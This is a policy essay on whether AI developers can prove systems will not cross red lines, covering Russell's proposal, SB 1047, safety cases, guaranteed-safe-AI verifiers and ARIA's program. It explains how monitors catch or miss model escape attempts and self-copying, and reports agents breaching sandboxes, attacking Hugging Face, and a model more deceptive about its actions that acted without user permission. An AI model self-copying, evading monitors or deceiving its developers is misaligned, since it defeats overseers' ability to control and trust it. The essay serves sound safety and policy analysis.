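Russell's nuclear example suggests the reply that reactor operators have no complete model of the world either. The blogger answers that fault tree analysis suits simple physical events, and that mental states are far more complex. This criticism of the analogy is fair, because engineers can list most of the ways a pipe fails, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways one person can mislead another. Even the looser standard would be difficult for any AI to meet for the red lines that depend on human minds.

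### Complexity that moves elsewhere

Russell's remedy is to build AI from parts that people understand. Suppose a developer replaced a language model with a program containing a million facts and rules, each written in plain notation. An official could understand every one of them and still be unable to predict whether the program would ever explain how to make nerve gas. That depends on what the facts imply together, and a million facts can form 10^24 different chains of four.

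Jilk saw a related problem in systems that put a layer of readable logic on top of less orderly software. He imagines an agent with an inner module that only announces whether the agent will choose a good action or a bad one. Its designers make it always announce "good", and they can easily prove that it does. The proof is worthless because the rest of the software decides what the agent does. Real layered designs are much better, but Jilk thinks they often verify the decision logic and leave out the hard part, how the system turns camera images into the terms that the logic uses. If a neural network does this, the system still contains a black box.

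Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives a historical reason to think that the hard part will always be large. He reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers who built human knowledge into their programs made early progress, then lost to researchers who relied on search and learning with ever more computing power. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build only the methods by which a machine can find them. Critics can use this against Russell. If capable systems are always learned, and learned systems are hard to read, then requiring systems to be readable would limit us to weak ones.

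Sutton was writing about performance, however, and his essay doesn't defend language models in particular. Russell said in his 2024 talk that language models, which learn to imitate people, are not the kind of system Sutton has in mind. In a reply soon after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that successful image-recognition networks rely on a good deal of human design, including a structure that lets them recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture.

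Tegmark and Omohundro offer another way around Sutton's lesson. A machine would learn by brute computation, and AI would then convert what it had learned into ordinary code that a prover can check. They concede that a system may need human-level intelligence to turn all its own black-box knowledge into code, in which case the method might arrive too late to control the first systems at that level.

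The strongest answer is that a developer can prove one thing about a system without understanding everything about it. Nobody can predict which move a top chess program will choose, but its programmers can prove that it will never make an illegal one, because a short piece of code generates the legal moves and the program picks from them. Russell's talk describes a more powerful version of this idea called a formal oracle, an AI that only chooses which mathematically valid step to take next in solving a problem. Since every step is valid, its conclusions follow from the information it was given, and it can't lie or manipulate. Russell thinks such systems would be fairly easy to prove safe and could still be enormously valuable.

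A neural network of any size could choose the steps, because the rules of inference supply the guarantee. But if a proof can rest on a simple boundary around a complex learned system, the rule might ban only language models used without such a boundary. An oracle would also fail to satisfy some red lines, since it would answer correctly if someone gave it the facts of chemistry and asked for a route to nerve gas.

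Hatfield-Dodds likes narrow, verified tools, but thinks that building them instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. A law could remove much of that disadvantage by binding every seller in a market, though it couldn't bind sellers in countries that didn't adopt it.

If capable systems must always be complex, the rule in its strict form would ban general-purpose AI, and Russell would be wrong to blame the companies' choice of technology. But nobody has proved that they must be. Sutton's evidence is a pattern in the history of research, and Rice's theorem does not rule out a capable system designed around a property that its makers can check. Those who propose such a system still have to show that it can be built.

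### A standard that people and ordinary software would fail

Critics can say that if the law demanded of everything the proof that Russell demands of language models, hospitals would have to close and shops would have little to sell. Nobody can prove that a doctor will never slander a patient or that a chemist will never tell a stranger how to make nerve gas, so licensing boards rely on examinations, a record of good conduct and the threat of punishment. Companies can likewise sell drones without proving that they can't crash, and DNA synthesizers without proving that they can't make smallpox.

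The blogger also argues that the Wright brothers didn't set out to make a safe aircraft. They and their contemporaries had to combine half a dozen ideas, including the wing's shape, the rudder and a light enough engine, before anyone knew what a safe aircraft would look like. Pilots died, but the blogger still thinks that building something first and making it safe afterwards is much safer in the long run. The blogger's only rule for language models would be a ban on using them where lives depend on them, which would do nothing about defamation or break-ins.

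Russell's rule applies to release, not to experiments, so it would have allowed the Wrights' flights but stopped them from selling tickets. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI being tested may reach other people's computers, whereas an experimental biplane mostly endangered its pilot.

Much of the objection fails if "proof" means what it does for drugs and reactors, because the law would then require of AI only what it already requires of other products.

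There are also good reasons to ask more of a widely used AI system than of a person. Someone who tricks one pharmacist has to start again with the next, but a prompt that defeats one copy of a model will usually defeat every copy. A pharmacist can also go to prison, which a model can't. These differences justify a stricter standard for machines, but they don't show that the standard should be mathematical certainty. They also apply to any AI sold in millions of identical copies, whatever its design.

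Ordinary software is harder to exempt because Russell proposes chips that require a proof before running any program. In the 2024 talk he suggested that software might in turn refuse to run on chips that don't check proofs, so that the whole market would switch quickly. A calculator could comply easily, since its developer only has to show that it never uses the network. But web browsers constantly run code from strangers, and operating systems routinely copy files. Their makers would have to specify which copying is authorized and then prove that millions of lines of old code satisfy that definition. Unless the law exempted such programs, it would remove much of the world's existing software along with the language models.

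## The reply that the requirement is meant to stop AI development

If nobody could supply the proof, the rule would act as a moratorium, and some people suspect that its supporters want this. On this view, it is worse than an openly declared moratorium because legislators might pass it thinking it was an ordinary safety rule. Critics often add that such rules help the biggest companies, or China.

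The best-known versions of this charge were made against proposals other than Russell's. *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, dismissed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development as "foolish" and "anti-humanist". Hoffman made the remark at a London festival where Russell had presented his red lines the day before, but Taylor doesn't quote Hoffman on those.

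The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this argument in 2024 against a California bill. He asked readers to imagine a law that held makers of electric motors liable whenever someone used a motor to do harm. A motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and its maker can't know which. Ng thought manufacturers would either close down or make motors too small to be useful, so the law would have the effect of a ban without mentioning one.

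Ng's analogy doesn't fit Russell's proposal exactly. Ng was objecting to liability for what customers do, whereas most of Russell's red lines concern what the system itself does, such as breaking into a computer, which a motor can't do on its own. The analogy fits weapons advice better, since that harm depends on a user who wants a weapon.

### What Russell has said he wants to stop

Public evidence that Russell wants some kind of halt goes back to that open letter, which he signed in March 2023. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They said they did not want a pause on AI in general, only a step back from "ever-larger unpredictable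 black-box models". Future systems would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter was therefore directed at the technology that Russell's red lines would later exclude, and it proposed a standard close to his. Russell complained that people misread it as a ban on research. He said he wanted a pause on developing and releasing more powerful models so that "regulation can catch up" (Sharma, 2025).

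In September 2025, at the launch of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, Russell said companies "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", according to The Verge's *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Russell also said the industry "must choose a different technology path".

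A month later Russell signed a Statement on Superintelligence, also organized by the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Russell said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same press release the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts "want to ban it" (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

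Russell's description fits only the Statement's first condition. A developer can try to meet a safety requirement through better engineering, but engineering can't guarantee public support. Under the Statement, a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would remain illegal if the public didn't support it. Russell's red lines don't require public support, so they are closer to an ordinary product standard than the Statement is.

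When an interviewer asked Russell in early 2026 why he wanted a moratorium, he said "It could be a very short moratorium", because anyone who developed safe AGI tomorrow could go ahead. But later in the same interview he said that companies' present way of building systems looked as though it was "never going to be safe", and that this was "the position that we are taking now" (Sinha, in *'AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct'*). That February he told an audience in New Delhi that training language models on vast amounts of text was "intrinsically unsafe", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). The moratorium would be short only if companies switched quickly to a technology that doesn't yet match the ability of current systems.

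He would also welcome a slowdown that happened without a law. He put the chance that the AI investment bubble will burst at 75 percent, and hoped that this would give "a decade of respite" in which to redirect the technology (Whitworth 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*). A critic could reasonably conclude that he wouldn't be sorry if his rule also caused a slowdown.

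But Russell has consistently argued that most of the benefits of AI would remain available. He called it "nonsense" that anyone who wants AI for medical diagnosis must also accept AGI that could destroy the world. In his 2024 talk to safety researchers, he imagined having to choose between shutting AI down and driving off a cliff. He offered tightly constrained systems, such as the formal oracles that only draw valid inferences, as a "third option", which someone who simply wanted to stop AI would have no reason to look for.

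Russell's example of medical diagnosis is only partly reassuring. A neural network that reads X-rays is a black box too, but if it can only report "fracture" or "no fracture", its developer can easily show that it will never copy itself or write about a real person, so the rule would allow its sale. A doctor who describes a puzzling case to a general-purpose language model would lose that tool, although the model may be far from AGI. Russell usually talks to journalists about stopping AGI, but his rule applies to any system that could cross a red line, including a modest chatbot that might defame someone.

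"Disguised" is the weakest part of the charge, because Russell says openly that companies must stop building general-purpose AI the way they do now until they can show it is safe. According to InternetUA, he wrote in The Guardian in September 2026 that humanity has the right to stop a technology that becomes unacceptably dangerous, even after trillions of dollars of investment. He denies that he wants to stop AI as such, and his search for alternatives supports that denial.

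### When the motive matters

Even if every supporter of red lines secretly wanted a halt, the rule might still be a good one. A sound fire code is still sound if a rival hotel lobbied for it. People also support the same rule for different reasons. Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter the same month he registered his own AI company, which may raise doubts about his motives but doesn't show that a pause would have been wrong.

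Someone with excellent motives may also propose a rule that does too much harm. Russell told the senators in 2023 that the potential benefits of AI motivate him. Critics can believe him and still expect his rule to stop most development.

Motive matters most where the law leaves officials to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Every safety case rests on some assumption, so an official who wanted to stop general-purpose AI could find a gap in any of them, while one who wanted to please the industry could approve the same safety case. Publishing in advance what evidence will be enough guards against both, but Russell has done this only loosely.

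In The Guardian, Russell put the acceptable risk of losing control of a superintelligent system at about one in 100 million per year. Ordinary testing can't establish a risk that low. By a standard statistical rule, a tester who wanted to be 95 percent sure would need to observe about 300 million years of operation without a failure, for example a million copies running for three centuries. Even that would not be enough if all the copies shared a flaw that appeared only in unusual circumstances. The developer would need to understand the design well enough to calculate the risk, as nuclear engineers do. Russell's figure would therefore rule out any superintelligent system that its makers understood only by testing it. He didn't propose the same figure for defamation, where it would be absurd.

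In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its new model, Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it because of its hacking abilities. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later, and the model went back on sale (Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*). Gilman was unimpressed that a supposedly very risky product was soon available for a monthly fee. The order showed that a government can take a language model off the market without ending AI development. But no one had stated the standard, and a suspension of this kind doesn't tell the next developer what to prove. Critics of Russell's rule can fairly ask him to do so.

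### People who do want a halt

Some campaigners say they want AI development to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than 20 years, refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by controls on the chips. He later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. PauseAI has asked governments to allow the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if developers can guarantee their safety. According to UnHerd (2026), the group ControlAI drafted Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

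These proposals apply to training or development. Under Russell's original rule, products would instead be checked for forbidden behaviors before sale, so laboratories could keep training larger models as long as they did not release them. People like Yudkowsky fear that a sufficiently capable system would be dangerous even before release. A rule on release would not give them the halt they want, and it might come too late to prevent the harm they expect.

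Events in 2026 gave people who want to stop AI development a good argument. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face were taking part in a test. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body meant to guard against such threats, accidentally launched an attack while testing a leading model (Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*). A requirement to prove good behavior before release would not, by itself, have prevented either attack.

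Russell's wording has moved the same way. In the interview with Sinha he described a rule under which a company could not "turn your system on" without convincing evidence, and in September he told NDTV that countries should have guarantees that uncontrollable AI "cannot be built, let alone deployed". The earlier a rule applies, the closer it comes to halting development, and this affects black-box models more than other designs. Aircraft engineers can calculate a good deal about a wing from its drawings, but a language model gets its abilities from training, so its developer has very little to analyze beforehand. Requiring proof of behavior before training would amount to a ban on training large models, whereas a rule on release would at least let the developer build the model and look for evidence.

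Even an explicit prohibition may change little at first. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), thought that no reasonable way of implementing the Statement on Superintelligence would pause or substantially affect AI development in the next few years, because the statement covers only actions with a substantial chance of bringing superintelligence about. Russell's red lines would affect products already on sale, so they could be more disruptive in the short run, even though they never mention a ban.

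### California's attempt

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, the closest legislators have come to trying out the argument. The bill covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than developers were then known to have used, and models of similar ability. It regulated these models' "hazardous capabilities" rather than their behavior. These included the ability to help someone kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon or do at least $500 million of damage by hacking critical infrastructure.

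Under the bill, developers had to decide before training a model whether they could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, even after other people had modified it. Critics objected that no developer could honestly certify this about a model that did not exist yet. Companies that publish their models' parameters also can't control what anyone does with them afterwards. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, called his essay on the bill "California's Effort to Strangle AI".

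The critics were right that certifying a large new model in advance would be close to impossible. But a developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model if it protected it from theft, kept the ability to shut it down, and wrote and followed a safety plan. After testing the model, the developer could release it with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. Developers who could make the determination were exempt from most of these duties, and a later draft renamed it a "limited duty exemption". If nobody had qualified, development could still have continued under those rules. Russell's rule resembles a license, since a developer without proof has no other route to market, so if nobody could supply proof, nobody could release a model.

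The safety plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not cause the listed harms, and companies worried that after a disaster a court would decide their assurance had been unreasonable. In August 2024 Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a long-established standard in negligence law. Under that standard, a court asks whether someone took sensible precautions, so a surgeon who operates competently is not negligent if the patient dies. A developer could meet the standard with a model that nobody understood, provided it took the precautions a careful developer would take.

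After this change, nobody could plausibly claim that no company could comply with the bill, yet much of the opposition remained. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that regulation should come from the federal government. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The two companies make the same kind of product, so presumably they were about equally able to comply. This suggests that people can call a standard impossible when they object to something else, such as its cost, the legal risk or the lack of a national rule. It doesn't show that such complaints are always insincere, and the new wording did fix a real problem.

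Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller models. He did not say that developers couldn't comply, so the veto is weak evidence about how politicians would treat a demand for proof.

Russell had written to California's leaders that August in support of the bill, together with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. They considered the bill a bare minimum. The version they supported would have let companies keep releasing models that nobody could prove safe. This is some evidence against the idea that Russell will accept only a halt, although people who want a strong law often support a weak one first.

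### Who would gain

The complaint that the requirement protects incumbents is hard to reconcile with the complaint that no one could meet it. If nobody could pass, the leading companies would lose the most, because they have the most products to withdraw. The rule would protect them only if a few could pass at great expense, or if legislators exempted existing models. Russell's answer in 2023 was to fine a developer 10 percent of its annual revenue when its system crossed a red line, which he said "puts the existential risk on the company" (Taylor). A large company would pay far more than a start-up, but it could also better afford the engineers to write the proof.

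The rule would probably fall hardest on developers who publish model parameters for free, since they have neither a barrier around the model nor paying users to cover the cost of compliance. Smaller companies also worry about who will write the rules. Roeland Decorte, who runs a small AI company, told Taylor at the 2023 festival that he feared the "founder voice will get lost" among large corporations, academics and politicians. He thought regulators would never have the expertise to know what was in an individual algorithm, and preferred investment in AI that people can explain. Russell wants much the same kind of AI, but would use the law to get it.

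At the same festival, Alex Younger, a former head of MI6, Britain's secret intelligence service, warned that if rules made innovation too difficult, "we will become dependent on China for our basic goods and services." A country's red line would apply to Chinese products sold there, just as car safety rules apply to imported cars. But it would not stop Chinese companies from developing better systems for China's own economy and armed forces, or from selling them elsewhere. This is a serious drawback, and it grows the longer the halt lasts.

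Russell replies that losing control of an AI system would endanger every country, whoever built it. He compares the problem with CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, which countries agreed by treaty to ban (NDTV). The comparison is awkward because he denies wanting a ban, and the treaty prohibited named chemicals, which makes it closer to an architecture ban than to a behavioral red line. The CFC ban was also easier to achieve because chemical companies could produce substitutes.

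Some Chinese experts appear to share the concern. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024) reported that Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, was among those who agreed on red lines at the 2024 Beijing meeting. The American and Chinese governments have also agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. But scientists can't bind their governments, and the nuclear agreement doesn't require anyone to give up a commercial product or open a laboratory to inspectors. If only one country adopted Russell's rule, much of the China objection would still apply.

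### The 2026 dispute over pace

For years, AI companies had warned that outsiders' rules would stop progress. In September 2026, some of their own leaders asked for slower development and were themselves suspected of trying to stop it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress, and compared his plan to a Formula 1 safety car, which slows the drivers without ending the race. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, setting common standards among leading companies in democracies, possibly with government regulation, and trying to bring authoritarian states into a wider agreement (InternetUA).

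Amodei wrote that a model reaching a certain level of ability should have certificates showing that it meets defined safety criteria, and Russell took this to mean that Amodei was really asking for red lines. They may still disagree about who could earn the certificates, since Amodei makes language models and presumably expects to earn certificates for them, while Russell doubts that anyone can.

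David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replied to the laboratories that they could slow down whenever they liked without anyone's approval. He saw their requests for government intervention as appeals for protection from competition. Aidan Gomez, founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, asked whether a "handful of select, market-dominant AI companies" should define the world's safety standards (Hindustan Times). Amodei argues that companies need the government's help, at least a waiver from competition law, because a court could treat an agreement to slow down as illegal collusion. According to Gilman, he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said that they would stop if everyone else did. A company that would stop only if its rivals did has a reason to want a law even if it doesn't expect to profit from one.

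In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026), of the policy institute Chatham House, thought people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. His worry applies more to standards that the leading companies write for themselves than to Russell's, which those companies would have trouble meeting.

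President Trump called fears of catastrophe fake, described AI and its data centers as the oil of the coming decades, and said that any legal limits would weaken the United States and help China (InternetUA). Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, agreed with Trump that people shouldn't overreact to predictions of extinction, but saw great value in political agreements on AI security because he feared what humans would do with AI. Several red lines, such as those against systems that break into computers or help make weapons, would appeal to someone with his concerns, even if that person doesn't expect human extinction.

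The call for a slower pace did not lead to a pause. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that by 19 November Anthropic had a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 in two versions. Anthropic was due to go public that day, and campaigners had called a protest at the company. Others had gone to court to make AI companies stop.

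## The view that language models could comply under a graded standard

Some researchers accept red lines but doubt that a developer has to prove anything about the neural network itself. They would let the developer argue from evidence that a breach is unlikely enough, and would ask for stronger evidence where the harm is worse or the system more capable. Under this graded standard, a company might be allowed to sell a language model as a homework tutor but not as an agent with access to a power station.

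The usual tool for applying a graded standard is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is based on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means only that the risk is not unacceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail what such an explanation could contain. Under its scheme, a regulator or industry committee approves a release if the estimated chance of a catastrophe over a stated period is below a threshold, for example 0.1 percent. The developer has to make the case again when the period ends.

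### Copying as a test case

A language model is stored as a very large file of parameters. To copy itself, it has to get that file onto a computer outside its developer's control and run it there. To show that this won't happen, a developer would first describe everything it plans to release, including the programs around the model and the staff who review its output. It would then claim specifically that the parameters will stay on the company's servers, instead of claiming vaguely that nothing terrible will happen.

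Clymer and colleagues divide that claim into smaller ones. One is that outsiders won't steal the file without help from the AI, and auditors can test this by trying to break in. A theft by outsiders would not breach a behavioral red line, since the model did nothing. The developer still has to prevent it, because the thief could run the model without its safeguards.

The remaining claims concern the AI's own behavior. Clymer and colleagues compare the AI to a robber near a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, because he is in jail, or because he doesn't steal.

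To argue that a model is *unable* to copy itself, the developer hires a red team to list the ways it might do so and to design harmless tasks that require the same skills. The tasks might include finding weaknesses in a login system, or opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, because a runaway copy would have to pay for its own computers. The testers then train the model on human demonstrations of these tasks. Without this training, the model might fail only because the prompt was poor or because it was hiding its abilities. If the trained model fails even at easier versions of the tasks, the developer has a margin of safety.

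This evidence can be strong, and it doesn't depend on understanding the network. This is also the only one of the three arguments that works for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the other two assume that the parameters are secure. But it stops working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expected that an AI able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy could probably also support itself and multiply on the internet. In 2024 they wrote that existing systems seemed utterly incapable of this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer of a comparable model could hardly claim that the model lacks the skill to enter other people's computers. To copy itself, a model must also move an enormous file unnoticed and find hardware to run it on, so the argument that a model can't do this is weaker than it was but may still hold for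 some models.

The second argument is that safeguards *prevent* the model from copying itself. The developer assumes that the model wants to escape and will use the best strategy available. Another program, often a second AI model, monitors its actions and blocks suspicious ones. In a mock-up of the real setting, testers measure how often escape attempts succeed and how often the monitor catches them. Suppose that one attempt in 100 succeeds, the monitor catches 49, and the other 50 fail unnoticed. If the developer shuts everything down the first time an attempt is caught, the chance that a success comes first is 1 in 50, or 2 percent. Clymer and colleagues point out that the true figure would be higher, because a model can learn from unnoticed failures, and they suggest letting it practice before the measurement starts.

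This argument fails when a system can think of escape routes that its testers can't, or when its work is too difficult for anyone to check easily. It can also fail if the barrier is badly built. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack had shown it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means running its models in sealed environments. In September an agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models attack the barriers.

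This second argument could satisfy the 2025 article's rule on copying but not Russell's own version, which also forbids attempts, because the developer concedes that the model may attempt it. Mowshowitz wants AI companies to adopt something like Russell's version internally and to treat any attempt as an incident, even when a safeguard stops it.

To satisfy Russell's version, the developer needs the third argument, that the model can be *trusted* not to copy itself even though it could. The evidence is a record of good behavior under varied and hostile testing, together with reasons to expect that behavior to continue after release. Those reasons are much harder to supply, because users may find a rare input that the testers missed, or the model might be behaving well only until it detects a good opportunity to misbehave.

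Clymer and colleagues suggest that several AI models could check one another, so that all of them would have to fail at once, just as cars have independent brakes so that one snapped cable doesn't cause a crash. This helps only if the models fail for different reasons. A single prompt might corrupt an agent and also disable the monitors that read the same text. Clymer and colleagues thought that making convincing arguments of this third kind for advanced systems would probably require fundamental research advances. Developers of language models are therefore least able to make the argument that comes closest to what Russell wants.

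"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" describes a fourth argument, for the safety of very powerful AI, in which a credible AI adviser vouches for the system. Someone would then have to show that the adviser was trustworthy. None of the 16 arguments the paper rates gets top marks on all three of its criteria, which are how practical the argument is now, how much confidence it could give and how well it would hold up as AI improves.

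### Safety cases at the AI companies

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) still called the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent", although other industries have used safety cases for decades. In 2025, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, with Clymer as a co-author, had sketched a safety case for a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and must not leak its secrets. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a company's commitment to write "an affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

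OpenAI made a firmer commitment on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that structured safety documents should be required before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and a grader rewards success. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be challenging, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of ability.

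According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines let several people stop a training run. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The senior reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each has a veto. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically.

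Clymer and colleagues had recommended a stronger form of the dissent, in which independent experts write an opposing "risk case" so that a regulator hears both sides, as a court does. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod, which killed 14 people even though the aircraft had a safety case. OpenAI's dissenters are colleagues of the people they criticize, so they know more than outsiders but have less freedom.

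The guidelines fall short of a red line. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that they cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI filled part of this gap in November, when it said it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. Mowshowitz thought full adoption of the September guidelines would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. He still doubted they would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, partly because they rely on a list of risks that nobody can be sure is complete.

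Outsiders have begun to check some of the claims. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will put six people inside the company for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will assess whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behavior, whether any model has attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The first three questions concern trust in the model, and the fourth concerns the safeguards around it. Apollo will publish its conclusions, though confidential information may be redacted. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but said they had less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged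 in September.

A graded standard can keep a language model off the market. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. By mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2. A provisional exclusion should work this way, with one model failing and a later one passing. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and a company less worried about another scandal or more harmed by a delay might have released the first model. Demonstrable compliance requires giving a regulator evidence before release, which this process does not yet do.

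OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers show adequate safeguards at each new threshold of ability. According to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

### Proof around a black box

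A regulator can certify either a model or a system. To certify a model, officials must be satisfied with how the neural network will respond to any prompt, wherever someone runs it. To certify a system, they must be satisfied with how the network, its monitors, connections and other software behave together in a particular setting. Arguments about inability and trust concern the model, while arguments about safeguards concern the system.

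For a system, the evidence could even be a mathematical proof, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Russell is one of the paper's 17 authors. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts, and the rule against copying shows how they fit together:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change its surroundings. Here it would list the company's computers, the links between them, the location of the parameter file and the effect of every command the AI can give.
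- The *safety specification* states exactly which outcomes are acceptable, for example that no part of the file ever reaches a computer missing from an approved list.
- The *verifier* checks whether the AI's actions satisfy the specification if the world model is accurate.

When a language model running inside such a system tries to send a message to an outside server, the command runs only if the verifier accepts a proof that the command can't carry any of the file out. Even an untrusted model can write the proof itself, because a false proof fails the check. The checking program can be a few hundred lines long, which is short enough for people to read.

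Nobody has to predict which command the language model will choose, because the proof covers every command that the verifier lets through. Dalrymple and colleagues state that the guarantee holds even if the AI inside remains uninterpretable, and that the approach doesn't depend on how developers produced that AI. In this paper at least, Russell supports a design in which a black-box model could meet a strict standard of proof, provided that it acts only through the verifier.

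The authors also grade the evidence, from 0 for no numerical guarantee to 10 for a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated tools that invent new attacks are at level 4. At level 8, the developer can calculate how much of the system's possible behavior the search has not yet covered. They say a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, so most of the testing that companies now do would fall short. They note that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release in 2022, and users got around its safeguards within a day.

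Even a proof at the top of the scale depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the world model has a small chance of being wrong at each step, the guarantee weakens the longer the system runs. If that chance is one in a million, the system is guaranteed to keep to its specification through 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 99.9 percent, but through a million steps the guaranteed probability is only about 37 percent. The actual risk of a violation may be much lower than this suggests, but the proof cannot establish that.

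Harmful advice is much harder to specify than copying, as the authors admit. They suggest that when people's actions can't be predicted, the world model should include everything they might do, and the verifier should require safety in every case. For weapons advice, the verifier would have to assume that any reader might have a laboratory and want to poison people, so the system would have to refuse to give most chemistry lessons.

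### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

The best-known attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a program of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple led. Its Technical Area 1 develops the mathematical tools. Technical Area 2, the part most relevant to language models, was to develop a general-purpose method for getting frontier AI to do work that comes with guarantees.

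ARIA cancelled Technical Area 2 (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI* program page). In an interview (ARIA, 2025), the program's leaders explained that they were probably going to reject every team that applied for the second phase. Frontier models were improving so fast that the leaders expected many of the abilities those teams would have developed to arrive soon anyway, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than before.

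The program then put more effort into the tools. The updated plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work. As evidence of what such agents can do, it cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program without help, which would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Possible uses of the toolkit include balancing energy grids and designing clinical trials. In a later update, its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can describe the relevant part of the world precisely.

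This change of plan only partly supports the middle position. Fast progress makes it more plausible that a black-box model could write the proofs a verifier needs. But rebuilding a program is different from proving it safe, and ARIA no longer funds a dedicated effort to build the general-purpose method. It has instead chosen specialized tools whose results a computer can check. A company could comply with many red lines by selling only such tools, but that would not help a company wanting to sell an assistant that will talk to anyone about anything.

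### Too weak, or too hard to write down

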